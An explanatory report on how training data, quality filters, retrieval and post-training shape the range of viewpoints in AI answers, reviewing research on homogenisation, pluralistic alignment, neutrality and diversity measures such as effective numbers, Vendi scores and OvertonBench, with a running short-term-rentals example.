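# Viewpoint diversity in AI answers: how training data, retrieval sources and filters affect minority perspectives

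## How an AI answer is produced and what a minority view is

Viewpoint diversity in AI answers is the number of distinct viewpoints that appear when AI systems answer a contested question, and how evenly they appear. The answers come from large language models, which are programs that learn the patterns of written language from huge collections of text. Companies then train these models to act as assistants. A viewpoint is a position plus the reasons people give for it. If one resident opposes a by-law because of its cost and another opposes it because it limits what owners may do, they hold different viewpoints even though they would vote the same way.

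The main worry is homogenisation, a fall in the variety of answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial Hivemind* that people who keep reading similar outputs may eventually come to think alike. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), who re-examine that work in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, insist that any claim of homogenisation needs a comparison. AI answers might be compared with human writing, web search results or an earlier model's answers, and the conclusion can depend on which is chosen. A narrow range is not always a fault, because an answer that gives one view may describe opinion accurately where almost everyone agrees.

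### From web pages to a written answer

To illustrate the process, suppose a city is debating whether to restrict short-term rentals, which are homes let to visitors for a few nights at a time. In this city, 55% of residents want a cap because each flat let to visitors is one that a tenant cannot have. Another 35% oppose a cap because many owners depend on the income. The remaining 10% also oppose a cap, but they blame high rents on zoning rules that forbid new building and think short-term rentals hardly matter.

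Developers begin by collecting text, much of it from the web, and choosing what to keep. They make some of these choices with quality filters, programs that score pages. A filter may accept a council report on rentals but reject a zoning campaigner's blog. Developers also decide how much weight to give each text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with public data and code for every stage. The team started with a cleaned pool of about 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained on a mix of about 6 trillion. They gave extra weight to text that scored well on quality, so a high-scoring page can count several times while other pages are left out.

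Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict what comes next in the chosen text. Given the opening of a sentence about short-term rentals, a base model can continue it in many ways, but it leans towards continuations that were common in its training text. These may not express views that are common among the city's residents.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The Olmo team used example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some standard. If the people or programs judging the answers rate a measured reply that weighs housing supply against owners' income higher than other replies, the model learns to give that reply. Companies also train models to answer in particular ways. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a character trait used in its training that describes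 Claude as presenting information without pressing people to change their minds.

People use a system built around a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that adds a chat interface, web access and content processing. Many systems perform retrieval, which means they fetch documents when a question arrives and add them to the model's input. AI search products cite those documents in the answer. For the rentals question, the documents might be a city housing study, two articles from national newspapers and an encyclopedia entry. These are all institutional sources, meaning text from established bodies.

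A safety filter, which blocks, refuses or softens content that its makers consider harmful, would hardly affect the rentals question, but it might block a tenant's question about how to occupy an empty holiday flat in protest. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each token partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer the next time.

Outsiders can trace these steps in detail for only a few models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists public internet text, public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models, but gives no proportions. It mentions deduplication and classification among the cleaning methods, and says that post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this lack of public information among the main gaps in the evidence on how developers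 build such systems. For the same reason, much of the research on viewpoint diversity has to infer how a model produces its answers from the answers themselves.

### What counts as a minority view

In this report, a minority view is one that few people in a stated population hold. People also use the phrase for the views of marginalised groups and for views critical of institutions, which are different things.

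In the imaginary city, an investor with twenty holiday flats may want no rules, not even fire inspections. Few residents agree, so this is a minority view, although the investor is not marginalised. Low-income tenants facing eviction may want a strict cap on rentals, which most residents also want. A model that used nothing these tenants wrote could still report their position in a newspaper's words but omit the reasons that matter most to them. A third group may suspect that the council undercounts the rentals because it earns tax from them. This view is critical of an institution, but most residents might share it. Evidence that AI answers lose one of these kinds of view therefore doesn't show that they lose the others.

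Whether a view is a minority view depends on the population being counted. The zoning argument has 10% support across the city, but it could have 40% among young tenants and 2% in the text that a model learned from. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim about representing people is incomplete unless it specifies whose judgments define success, and they show how a good overall match can mislead. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size would answer yes to a question. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is wrong about both, yet its overall figure of 50% is correct. Agreement with a national average is therefore weak evidence that a model represents any minority within the nation.

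### Where variety can disappear

The zoning argument can fail to reach a reader in four ways. The model may leave it out of a single answer by mentioning two sides and stopping. It may leave it out of repeated answers by giving everyone who asks the same two-sided account. Rival models may give that account as well, so switching products doesn't help. Or the argument may be lost over time, if an older model offered it but its successors do not. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes between a single output, a whole system and the ecosystem of all models in use.

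Viewpoints can vary within an answer, across one model's answers to the same question, or across models, and variety at one of these levels is weak evidence of variety at the others. A model that gives the same careful survey of all three viewpoints every time varies within each answer but not across answers. If a model instead argues for one side per answer and picks the side anew each time, a researcher who asks it a hundred times will see a range of views, while a hundred people who ask it once will each see only one side. Five models with five different fixed opinions provide variety across models, but someone who uses only one of them won't see it.

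Jiang and colleagues measured two of these losses separately. They put 100 open-ended questions to 25 models, collected 50 answers to each question from each model, and scored how similar the answers were, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Within a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same question exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The questions came from a collection that is more than half creative writing, so the figures bear only indirectly on political disagreement. Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute how much of the similarity reflects similar ideas.

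A model may also be able to give views that it does not give unless asked. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked models for stories about well-known members of various professions. In ten tries, a model named between 1.9 and 4 different people on average. When the researchers asked for alternatives, every model produced more. A follow-up question may likewise produce the zoning argument, but this helps only readers who suspect that something is missing.

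Minority views can be lost over time because developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text generated by models or other programs. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. If the teacher rarely expresses a viewpoint, that viewpoint will be rare in the student's training data, however common it is among people.

### Overton, distributional and steerable pluralism

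*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) separates three goals for AI answers that people tend to confuse. It starts by distinguishing correct answers from reasonable ones. A correct answer is one that somebody can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or significant swaths of the population agree with it. For example, there is a correct answer to how many holiday flats the city has licensed, but several reasonable answers to whether it should cap them.

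An answer has *Overton pluralism* if it presents all the reasonable viewpoints on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. For example, an answer about capping holiday rentals might say: "Many residents want a cap, because each holiday flat is one fewer home for tenants. Others would leave owners free, since the income pays their mortgages. A smaller group thinks the rentals are a distraction and would change the zoning rules so that more homes get built." Someone has to decide which views count as reasonable. If they include too many, the result is false balance, in which a weak position looks as well supported as a strong one. If they choose by popular support, a view with 10% support probably qualifies, but one with 0.5% may not.

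A model has *distributional pluralism* if its repeated answers match the spread of opinion in a stated population. A single answer may give only one view, such as "Yes, the city should cap them, because tenants need the homes", provided that about 55 answers in 100 take that view, about 35 defend the owners' income and about 10 make the zoning case. This suits researchers who want to simulate a survey. It seems less fair when a person asks only once, because nine times out of ten the answer leaves out the zoning argument. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that a general-purpose assistant has no obvious target population, and that a faithful copy of opinion includes harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

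A model has *steerable pluralism* if it can faithfully answer from a viewpoint the user names. Asked to argue as a zoning reformer would, such a model might write, "A cap frees some flats once. Letting people build on every street adds homes year after year." The answer is faithful if people who hold the view would recognise it as theirs. A model that has learned about a group only from outsiders may return a stereotype instead. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, which concerns car-free streets, the user tells the model to put access for people with limited mobility first. Because this instruction names a priority, the model has less room to guess what "disabled people think".

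A single product can meet some of these goals and not others. For example, an assistant might survey every reasonable view when asked, but refuse to argue for any of them and give everyone the same survey, word for word.

### Accuracy and neutrality are separate matters

An answer can be true and still narrow. When Kirsten and colleagues asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the models gave Euclid's proof every time. That proof is correct, but mathematicians know of at least 200. An answer can also include a range of views and contain false claims. For example, a survey of five opinions on short-term rentals is no better for including one that rests on an invented vacancy rate.

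Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that nobody can achieve it completely, because a moderate position is still a position and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Developers can therefore only approximate neutrality, for instance by refusing to answer, avoiding the question or presenting several reasonable views. Refusal treats all sides alike but gives the user no information, and it might even keep members of a minority from learning their rights.

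Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a testable definition of political neutrality. Among the answers for which no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, the neutral answer is the one that the two sides approve of most equally. A refusal can be free of slant and still fail this standard, because another answer would please both sides more. In their study of 7,434 Americans and 20 disputed issues, the answers that most often met the standard gave one short paragraph to each side and ended by acknowledging trade-offs.

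On short-term rentals, such an answer could satisfy both the supporters of a cap and the owners without mentioning zoning. The definition can include more than two groups, but only if somebody has identified the third group beforehand. Covering more views can also make an answer do worse on this measure, because adding one group's argument may annoy another and long answers are harder to read. In a comparison of only seven models, *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that those covering more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted to readers.

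### How small losses compound

A view can vanish even if no single stage suppresses it. Let *p* be the view's share before some stage, and suppose the stage passes it on at a fraction *w* of the rate for other views. The new share is *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*). The arithmetic is simpler with odds, the ratio of the view's share to the combined share of all other views, because each stage multiplies the odds by its *w*.

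The zoning argument starts with a 10% share, or odds of 1 to 9. If text selection, post-training and retrieval each pass it on at half the rate of other views (*w* = 0.5), its odds fall to 1 to 18, then 1 to 36, then 1 to 72, a share of about 1.4%. With *w* = 0.8 at each stage, the share still falls to about 5.4%, a little over half its starting level. An answer with room for two or three viewpoints would probably leave out a view with either share.

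These values of *w* are illustrative and were not measured. The example also assumes that the stages act independently, which they may not. For example, a model trained on little text about zoning reform might make poor use of a retrieved page that argues for it, and the joint loss would then be worse than the loss calculated by multiplication.

A stage can also have a *w* above 1, for example if retrieval fetches the campaigner's blog that the quality filter removed. If two stages halve the odds and another multiplies them by four, the view ends where it started, at 10%. Post-training could raise or lower variety, depending on whether one looks within a single answer or across repeated answers. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback can lead models to present several reasonable views in an answer, while Sorensen and colleagues report early findings that standard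 post-training makes repeated answers match the spread of human opinion less closely. The same training could thus make the zoning argument more likely to get a sentence in an answer that surveys several views, but less likely ever to be the one an answer supports.

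## Measuring variety from the answers themselves

Researchers can measure how varied a set of AI answers is from the answers alone. They first decide which answers count as the same, then summarise how the answers are spread across the different kinds. The summary uses simple arithmetic that ecologists worked out for counting species. Researchers disagree mostly about which answers count as the same.

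### The effective number

Suppose someone asks a model a hundred times whether a city should restrict short-term rentals and sorts the answers by viewpoint. Sixty support a cap, thirty defend the owners' income and ten blame the zoning rules, so a plain count gives three viewpoints. The count would also be three if 98 answers supported a cap and the other two viewpoints appeared once each, though most people would call that set much narrower.

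The *effective number* takes this unevenness into account. It is the number of equally common viewpoints that would be as diverse as the observed mix, and its formula is

exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where *p* is the share of each viewpoint, ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up over all the viewpoints. For shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the values of *p* ln *p* are −0.306, −0.361 and −0.230. They add up to −0.898, and exp(0.898) is about 2.45, so the answers are roughly as varied as two and a half equally common viewpoints. Ecologists call this measure Hill-Shannon diversity.

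| Shares of the viewpoints | Plain count | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 3 | 2.45 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 3 | 1.12 |
| 87%, and thirteen others at 1% each | 14 | 2.05 |

Effective numbers also make ratios meaningful. If one model gives four equally common viewpoints and another gives two, the first scores twice as high.

The score depends on the sizes of the shares, not on which viewpoint holds each share. If the zoning argument rose to 60% and support for a cap fell to 10%, the score would still be 2.45. Very different patterns can also score almost the same, as the table shows for two evenly matched viewpoints and for one dominant viewpoint with thirteen rare ones. Anyone interested in minority views therefore needs the shares as well as the effective number.

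### Sentence embeddings and the Vendi score

Sorting a million answers by hand is impractical, so researchers usually compare them using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. Jiang and colleagues represented texts this way. If two embeddings are drawn as arrows, the cosine of the angle between them measures how similar the texts are. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a value near 0 means the texts are largely unrelated. Averaging the cosine over all pairs gives one figure for a whole set of answers.

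Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that this average becomes less informative as variety grows. Suppose a large set of answers falls evenly into groups that have nothing in common with one another. Going from two groups to four lowers the average similarity from 0.5 to 0.25, but going from 20 to 40 lowers it only from 0.05 to 0.025, although the variety doubles in both cases.

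Their alternative, the Vendi score, turns similarities into an effective number. The researcher makes a square table of the similarity between every pair of *n* answers and divides every entry by *n*. She then computes the table's eigenvalues, which describe how much of the variation lies in each independent direction. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so she can use them as the shares in the formula above. The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and *n* if no two have anything in common.

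For two answers with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a Vendi score of about 1.38. If she instead gives each pair of rental answers a similarity of 1 when they share a viewpoint and 0 when they don't, the Vendi score is 2.45, the same as before. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a benchmark of such measures, notes that most measures based on how a whole dataset is distributed can be read as effective numbers in this way.

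The Vendi score needs no outside reference, but its usefulness depends on the similarity function the researcher chooses. Friedman and Dieng also advise using it alongside a separate measure of quality, since a set of unrelated nonsense sentences would score very well.

### Different words for the same thing

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, show how varied wording can hide identical content. In their example, someone asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The five replies in one set, including "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful", are worded differently but all mean "not much". The replies in a second set also differ in content, ranging from "Pretty much everything" to "Why do you even care?"

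To test existing measures, Tevet and Berant paid people to write sets of replies with either high or low variety of content, and encouraged them to vary the wording in both cases. A good measure of content variety should distinguish the two kinds of set. Measures that count overlapping strings of words did poorly. Programs trained to judge whether sentences are similar did better, and human raters did much better than any program. Tevet and Berant also found that raising a model's temperature, the setting that makes its choice of words more random, mostly changed the form of its output rather than the content.

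The programs they tested are now old, but later work has similar findings. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports that form-based and content-based measures show little agreement, and that the content-based ones are more reliable.

Embeddings can also make the opposite mistake and treat opposed claims as nearly the same. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" with the same sentence containing "is not". A common embedding program gave the pair a similarity of 0.94. At that similarity, the two contradictory statements would have a Vendi score of about 1.14, barely above the score of 1 for a single statement. This is a serious weakness for studying viewpoints, because "the city should cap rentals" and "the city should not cap rentals" share a topic and almost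 all their words.

### Counting claims instead of comparing texts

Wright and colleagues avoid this problem by breaking answers into claims. They studied 27 models from four families: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT. The oldest came out in late 2022 and the newest, GPT-5, in August 2025. The 155 topics include general ones, such as nuclear weapons and marriage, and others specific to 12 countries, such as K-pop and the Falklands War. For each topic they used the same 200 prompts, built from templates such as "write me an essay about [topic]". Every model answered each prompt once from memory and once with passages retrieved from the web, which produced 1.7 million answers.

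Another model then extracted the separate claims about the topic from the answers, three sentences at a time, for a total of about 70 million. The team grouped claims that mean the same thing using a program that judges entailment, which is whether one sentence must be true if another is. Two claims match only if each entails the other. "Short-term rentals raise rents in the old town" entails "short-term rentals raise rents somewhere in the city", but the reverse doesn't hold, so those two wouldn't match. Checking every pair would have taken too long, so the program compared each claim only with the six nearest to it by embedding. In a trial run, those six included 98.4% of the matches found among the nearest ten.

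An AI judge that the team had checked against human ratings scored each group on a five-point scale for how well its claims belonged together. The entailment method averaged 4.17, and grouping by embeddings alone averaged 3.48. But about 14% of the claims that the entailment method left ungrouped belonged in a group, compared with 0.4% for embeddings.

The researchers then computed the effective number of claims, after a correction for sampling. A varied source has many rare claims, and a sample of fixed size misses more of them than it does for a repetitive source. Equal samples therefore flatter the repetitive one. The correction relies on *coverage*, the estimated share of a source's total output that belongs to groups already in the sample:

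coverage = 1 − (*f*₁/*n*) × [(*n* − 1)*f*₁ / ((*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)]

Here *n* is the number of claims in the sample, *f*₁ is the number of groups that contain one claim, and *f*₂ is the number that contain two. If a sample of 1,000 claims has 100 groups with one claim and 50 with two, coverage is about 0.90, so roughly one in ten further claims would belong to a new group. For each topic, the researchers randomly discarded claims from the better-covered models until every model's coverage matched the lowest.

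For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure on up to 40 top Google results for each topic. Coverage was usually lower for these pages than for the models, and the researchers could not raise it, so the figure for search is probably too low.

#### Newer models, search and retrieval

Diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 had more than five times the effective number of claims of GPT-4o, which was released a year earlier. These results are evidence against the common assumption that AI answers are steadily becoming more alike, at least for factual material and up to 2025.

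Search still beat every model, averaging 3,110 effective claims per topic against 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. That makes search 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the research, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), incorrectly describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, when the figures make it about 16% less varied.

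The comparison applies to people as a group because it pools dozens of web pages and 200 differently worded requests. One person might open only two pages or read one answer. Someone who reads only the first search result could easily see fewer claims than someone who reads a long answer from GPT-5.

In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between the AI models, retrieval added about 657 effective claims per topic to the roughly 940 in answers from memory. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, those with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had about 219 more effective claims, and those with 27 billion or more had about 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more, which would concentrate their answers on the same well-known material, but they didn't test this. The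 size comparison adjusts for model version, so it is compatible with newer models being more diverse.

#### Whose knowledge appears

The gain from retrieval was larger for general topics and topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for topics from the other countries. It was also larger where the search results for a country's topics were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73 across 13 groups of topics. The team ran its searches from the US region, which may have left it with poorer material on some countries.

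To see whose knowledge the models had learned, the researchers chose eight countries with a large local-language Wikipedia. They compared claims the models made from memory with the English and local-language articles on the same subjects. For five of the countries, the answers reflected a significantly wider range of claims from the English articles. The local-language articles had no significant lead for any country. All the prompts were in English, so the result can't show what a person asking in Korean or Portuguese would get. It does suggest that an English speaker who asks about another country mostly gets the account in English-language sources.

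Wright and colleagues list several limitations. They chose many of the topics by hand, sometimes for countries they were not from, and left out obscure topics by requiring a reasonably developed Wikipedia article. Two hundred prompts can't represent everything people ask. Strict matching treats partly overlapping claims as entirely different. They tested only one retrieval set-up, and real systems vary more. They also did not measure whether claims were true or relevant, so an invented licence figure would raise a model's score.

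The measure also counts facts and arguments alike. On short-term rentals, adding ten dates and licence counts to an answer adds ten claims, while adding the zoning argument might add only one or two. A model could therefore become much more diverse on this measure and still leave out the same minority view. The results are good evidence about the range of information in AI answers, but weaker evidence about the range of opinion.

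The choice of measure also affected the findings. When the researchers scored the same answers by average embedding similarity, search still scored as more diverse than the models, but the differences by model size and retrieval disappeared, as did most of the improvement over time. Only two models stood out, one of which was GPT-5.

### Do different models converge?

*Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known argument for convergence, relies on the kind of embedding average that hid those differences. Jiang and colleagues drew their questions from a collection of 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They give individual examples as well as the high similarity scores described earlier. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models from the same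 developer wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

Their most famous example is a request for a metaphor about time. They converted the answers from all 25 models to embeddings and projected these onto two dimensions. The answers formed two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this in 2026 with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They first showed that the two-dimensional plot captured only 25–41% of the variation in their own embeddings. Then, instead of using embeddings, they had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to.

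A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, followed by a long tail of rarer images such as glaciers, candles and calligraphers. The figures add up to more than 100% because some answers gave several metaphors. The effective number was 6.23, but much of the tail came from those answers. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number fell to 1.86.

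The reanalysis thus finds one dominant idea and many rare ones instead of two clusters, but the models still show little variety. In answers from 43 of the original models, the river was even more common, at 90.2%, while weaving images made up only 3.3%. Time was also among the least diverse of the 12 metaphor topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it exaggerates how narrow the models are in general. If the rarer metaphors already appear without special effort, a different prompt might bring out more of them. The same researchers also tested this.

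#### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Their more general objection is to the comparison with randomly paired questions. Two answers about time will resemble each other more than an answer about time resembles one about oxygen, whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues report similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 for the random pairs, which makes 0.8 look extraordinary, but they describe these pairs as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline.

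Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified these pairs with two methods, which gave median similarities of 0.70 and 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Two answers can thus get a high score because they share a topic, a length and a chatty tone, even if they make different points.

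Some of the original finding survives this test. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to add variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found an average similarity of about 0.8 within their newer models, so the pattern persisted in a newer generation. The evidence doesn't show how much of the similarity reflects shared ideas. It also doesn't show whether people would give more varied answers to the same questions, and people have long used metaphors such as "time is a river" too.

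#### Comparing models with people

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, supply part of the missing comparison. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages from a public collection in which volunteers had written answers, usually about three per prompt. They collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

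Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, answers from different models 0.750, and answers from different people 0.657. Comparing different models with different people is fairer than comparing one model with several people, because a person can't answer the same question afresh 50 times. In that fairer comparison, the models' answers were more alike than the people's in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque. Switching models recovered some variety, but less than asking another person would.

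The finding about repetition within a model held with two other embedding programs and with a simple count of shared letter sequences. It also held when the researchers cut all the answers to 500 characters, which matters because the models wrote about four times as much as the people did.

These checks still don't separate ideas from style. Assistants tend to share a tidy, explanatory style, while volunteers' styles vary more, and both embeddings and letter sequences reflect that difference. Davey and colleagues used only one embedding program to measure the similarity between different models, and they tested none of the leading commercial models. Their work makes it likely that AI answers are more alike than human ones, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is in content.

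### One-word answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) uses one-word answers, which leave no room for differences in style. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", usually eight times each, and counted exact matches. The models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and include recent Claude, Gemini, Grok and Chinese models.

*Oak* made up 95% of all the answers about trees. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80%. When the prompt asked for any word, 46% of the answers were *serendipity*. Without the one-word rule, 95% of the replies about trees still gave oak first, so the rule didn't create this agreement. The models weren't simply choosing the most common word either. Of the words they gave in each category, the one most common in general use was the top answer in only 14 categories, and *serendipity* is a rare word.

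Parikh compared the models with American students, using the first answer each student wrote in an older survey that asked them to list members of various categories. Only 31% of students began their list of trees with oak. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories covered by both sources. For the 14 categories with full human data, he counted each model as one person by using only its most frequent answer. The effective number of answers averaged 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

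The missing answers were often ordinary. Orange was the first fruit that 14% of the students named, but it appeared in only 3 of the models' 828 answers. When models didn't give the most common answer, they tended to give the same second choice. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup. When a smaller panel of 44 models was asked for an "unusual fruit", durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the answers.

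In one of the exceptions, the result depends heavily on which people were asked. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named their own, the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. A worldwide sample of people would presumably have given far more varied answers. The census also didn't test students and models under the same conditions, since the students answered around 2004 and were making lists, while the models had to give one word. Still, the gap for trees and fruit is large, and differences in wording style can't explain it.

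The census doesn't show a general improvement over time. Within OpenAI's GPT series, newer models tended to give answers closer to those of other models, although Wright and colleagues found GPT-5 much more diverse than its predecessors. Both results can be right, because a model may always name the same tree first and still mention many more facts than older models in a long essay about trees. For minority views, the first answer probably matters more when people ask short questions, and the less common claims matter more when they ask for an overview.

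Parikh also used models with public intermediate versions, including Olmo 3, to trace when the agreement appears during training. The one-word answers show that models from competing companies can make the same choice even when there is no right answer and no obvious reason to agree. His method does not directly measure opinions, and no one is disadvantaged when a model picks oak over elm.

### Comparing answers with everything that would have been valid

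An effective number measures variety only among the answers that appeared. Kirsten and colleagues instead estimate how much of the space of valid answers a model covers. For their stories about well-known members of a profession, they used Wikipedia's lists of notable people as the reference. All the models combined mentioned between 2% and 24% of the people listed, depending on the profession.

Low coverage could mean that a model hasn't learned the other names or that it has learned them but doesn't output them. To tell these apart, the researchers compared *accessible diversity*, the variety that appears when people simply ask, with *latent diversity*, the variety that appears when someone keeps asking and rules out every name already given. In the most extreme case, accessible diversity was only a hundredth of latent diversity. Making the sampling more random didn't widen coverage much,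 which fits Tevet and Berant's finding that temperature mainly changes the form of answers.

In 22% of the follow-up rounds, asking for more names produced no new valid one, usually because the model repeated a name that the researchers had excluded. For Qwen 2.5, an older model, 71% of the names were invalid. A measure that counted distinct names without checking them would have counted those errors as diversity.

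Coverage is a more relevant measure for minority views because it can show that a view is missing. But it requires a list of what could have been said, and that list has its own bias. Kirsten and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia's lists are incomplete. Someone making a list for the rentals debate might forget the zoning argument too. The OvertonScore addresses this problem by asking people whether an answer represents their own view.

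### A baseline, and content rather than style

The right baseline for measuring variety depends on the concern. If the concern is that AI writing will displace human writing, the baseline should be people's answers to the same questions. If it is that people are giving up search engines for chatbots, the baseline should be search results.

Human baselines are becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues paid online workers to answer three prompts, then dropped the answers because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Older collections avoid that problem but reflect the people who happened to take part, such as American students from two decades ago.

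The measure also has to capture content, and no current measure does so reliably for long answers on contested questions. Embeddings mix ideas with tone and can miss a "not". Exact matching works only for single words. Splitting text into claims handles meaning better but gives a trivial fact the same weight as a reason. Language models can label ideas directly, as they did for the metaphors, but Schaeffer and colleagues warn that a model judging other models' text may favour writing like its own, and that its ratings can shift with the wording of the instructions. Quality has to be checked separately. The smallest models in Davey and colleagues' work seemed unusually diverse in Japanese and Basque until the researchers read the output and found much of it incoherent.

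Schaeffer and colleagues propose testing automatic measures against human judgment before relying on them. Researchers would ask people whether pairs of answers express the same idea, then check which measure agrees with those judgments and at what threshold. Tevet and Berant did a small version of this in 2020, but nobody has repeated it with current models and the kinds of open-ended questions people ask them. For the rentals debate, researchers would show residents two answers and ask whether both make the same argument before deciding what similarity score counts as agreement.

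## Measuring whether people find their own views in the answers

Researchers need to know what people think before they can tell whether AI answers leave out a view such as the zoning argument. They first used opinion surveys. More recently, they have asked people to read AI answers and say whether their own view is there.

### Comparing a model with an opinion survey

In the survey method, researchers give a model multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls and compare how often the model and the public choose each option. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues used American surveys in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) and found large gaps between the models' answers and those of demographic groups. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues soon extended the method to many countries. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues' summary of that work, the models leaned towards Western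 opinion, and telling them to answer as a particular population could produce harmful stereotypes.

A simple measure of the gap is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. In the imaginary city, 55% of residents support a cap, 35% defend the owners' income and 10% blame the zoning rules. Suppose a model gives these views in 60%, 40% and 0% of its answers. The differences are 5, 5 and 10 points, so the distance is 10 points, or 0.10. For the model to match the city, 10 of every 100 answers would have to change.

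A model that gave the three views in 45%, 35% and 20% of its answers would also have a distance of 0.10, so erasing the smallest view and doubling it get the same score. The measure can also miss errors about groups. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model swaps the opinions of two groups, and the distance is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 within each group.

Fixed options can also hide the reasons behind an answer. If the only survey question is whether the city should cap rentals, owners and zoning reformers both answer "no", but for different reasons. The option a model picks may also differ from the view it expresses in writing. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), which studies the topics that models raise, cites work by Röttger and colleagues (2024) in which results changed greatly with the wording of the prompt, or when open questions replaced forced choices. Most people ask chatbots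 open questions, so a survey score is weak evidence of what they will read.

A model may also have learned more about opinion than its answers reflect. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) cites a finding that models are generally more accurate when they directly state what percentage of a population holds each view than when those percentages are calculated from their repeated answers.

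### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan and colleagues dropped the fixed options and asked people whether they felt represented. For their benchmark, OvertonBench, they recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matching the population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. They chose 60 questions on which people disagree about values. Fifteen came from Model Slant, an earlier project on political slant in AI answers, and covered subjects such as gun control, tariffs and the death penalty. The other 45 came from PRISM, a collection of questions by people from around the world, and included "Is piracy theft?" and "Are 'soulmates' real?"

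Each participant received three questions at random, so about 60 people answered each one. They first wrote a short statement of their own view. They then read answers from eight models and rated, from 1 to 5, how far each answer represented their perspective. Finally, they voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

The votes determine what counts as a viewpoint. A program adapted from Polis, a system for mapping opinion in large groups, puts people who voted similarly in the same group, even if they word their objections differently. The program also sets the number of groups, which ranged from 3 for the question on trans rights to 19 for the one on firing government workers.

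On average, participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. Some of that difference comes from the method, because the program groups people who voted alike. The groups also appear to overlap, since participants approved of nearly half the statements from other groups. The researchers supplied some opening statements because the first participants would otherwise have had nothing to vote on. A language model wrote these statements for the PRISM questions, which gave it some influence over how the groups formed.

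#### The formula and the gun-control example

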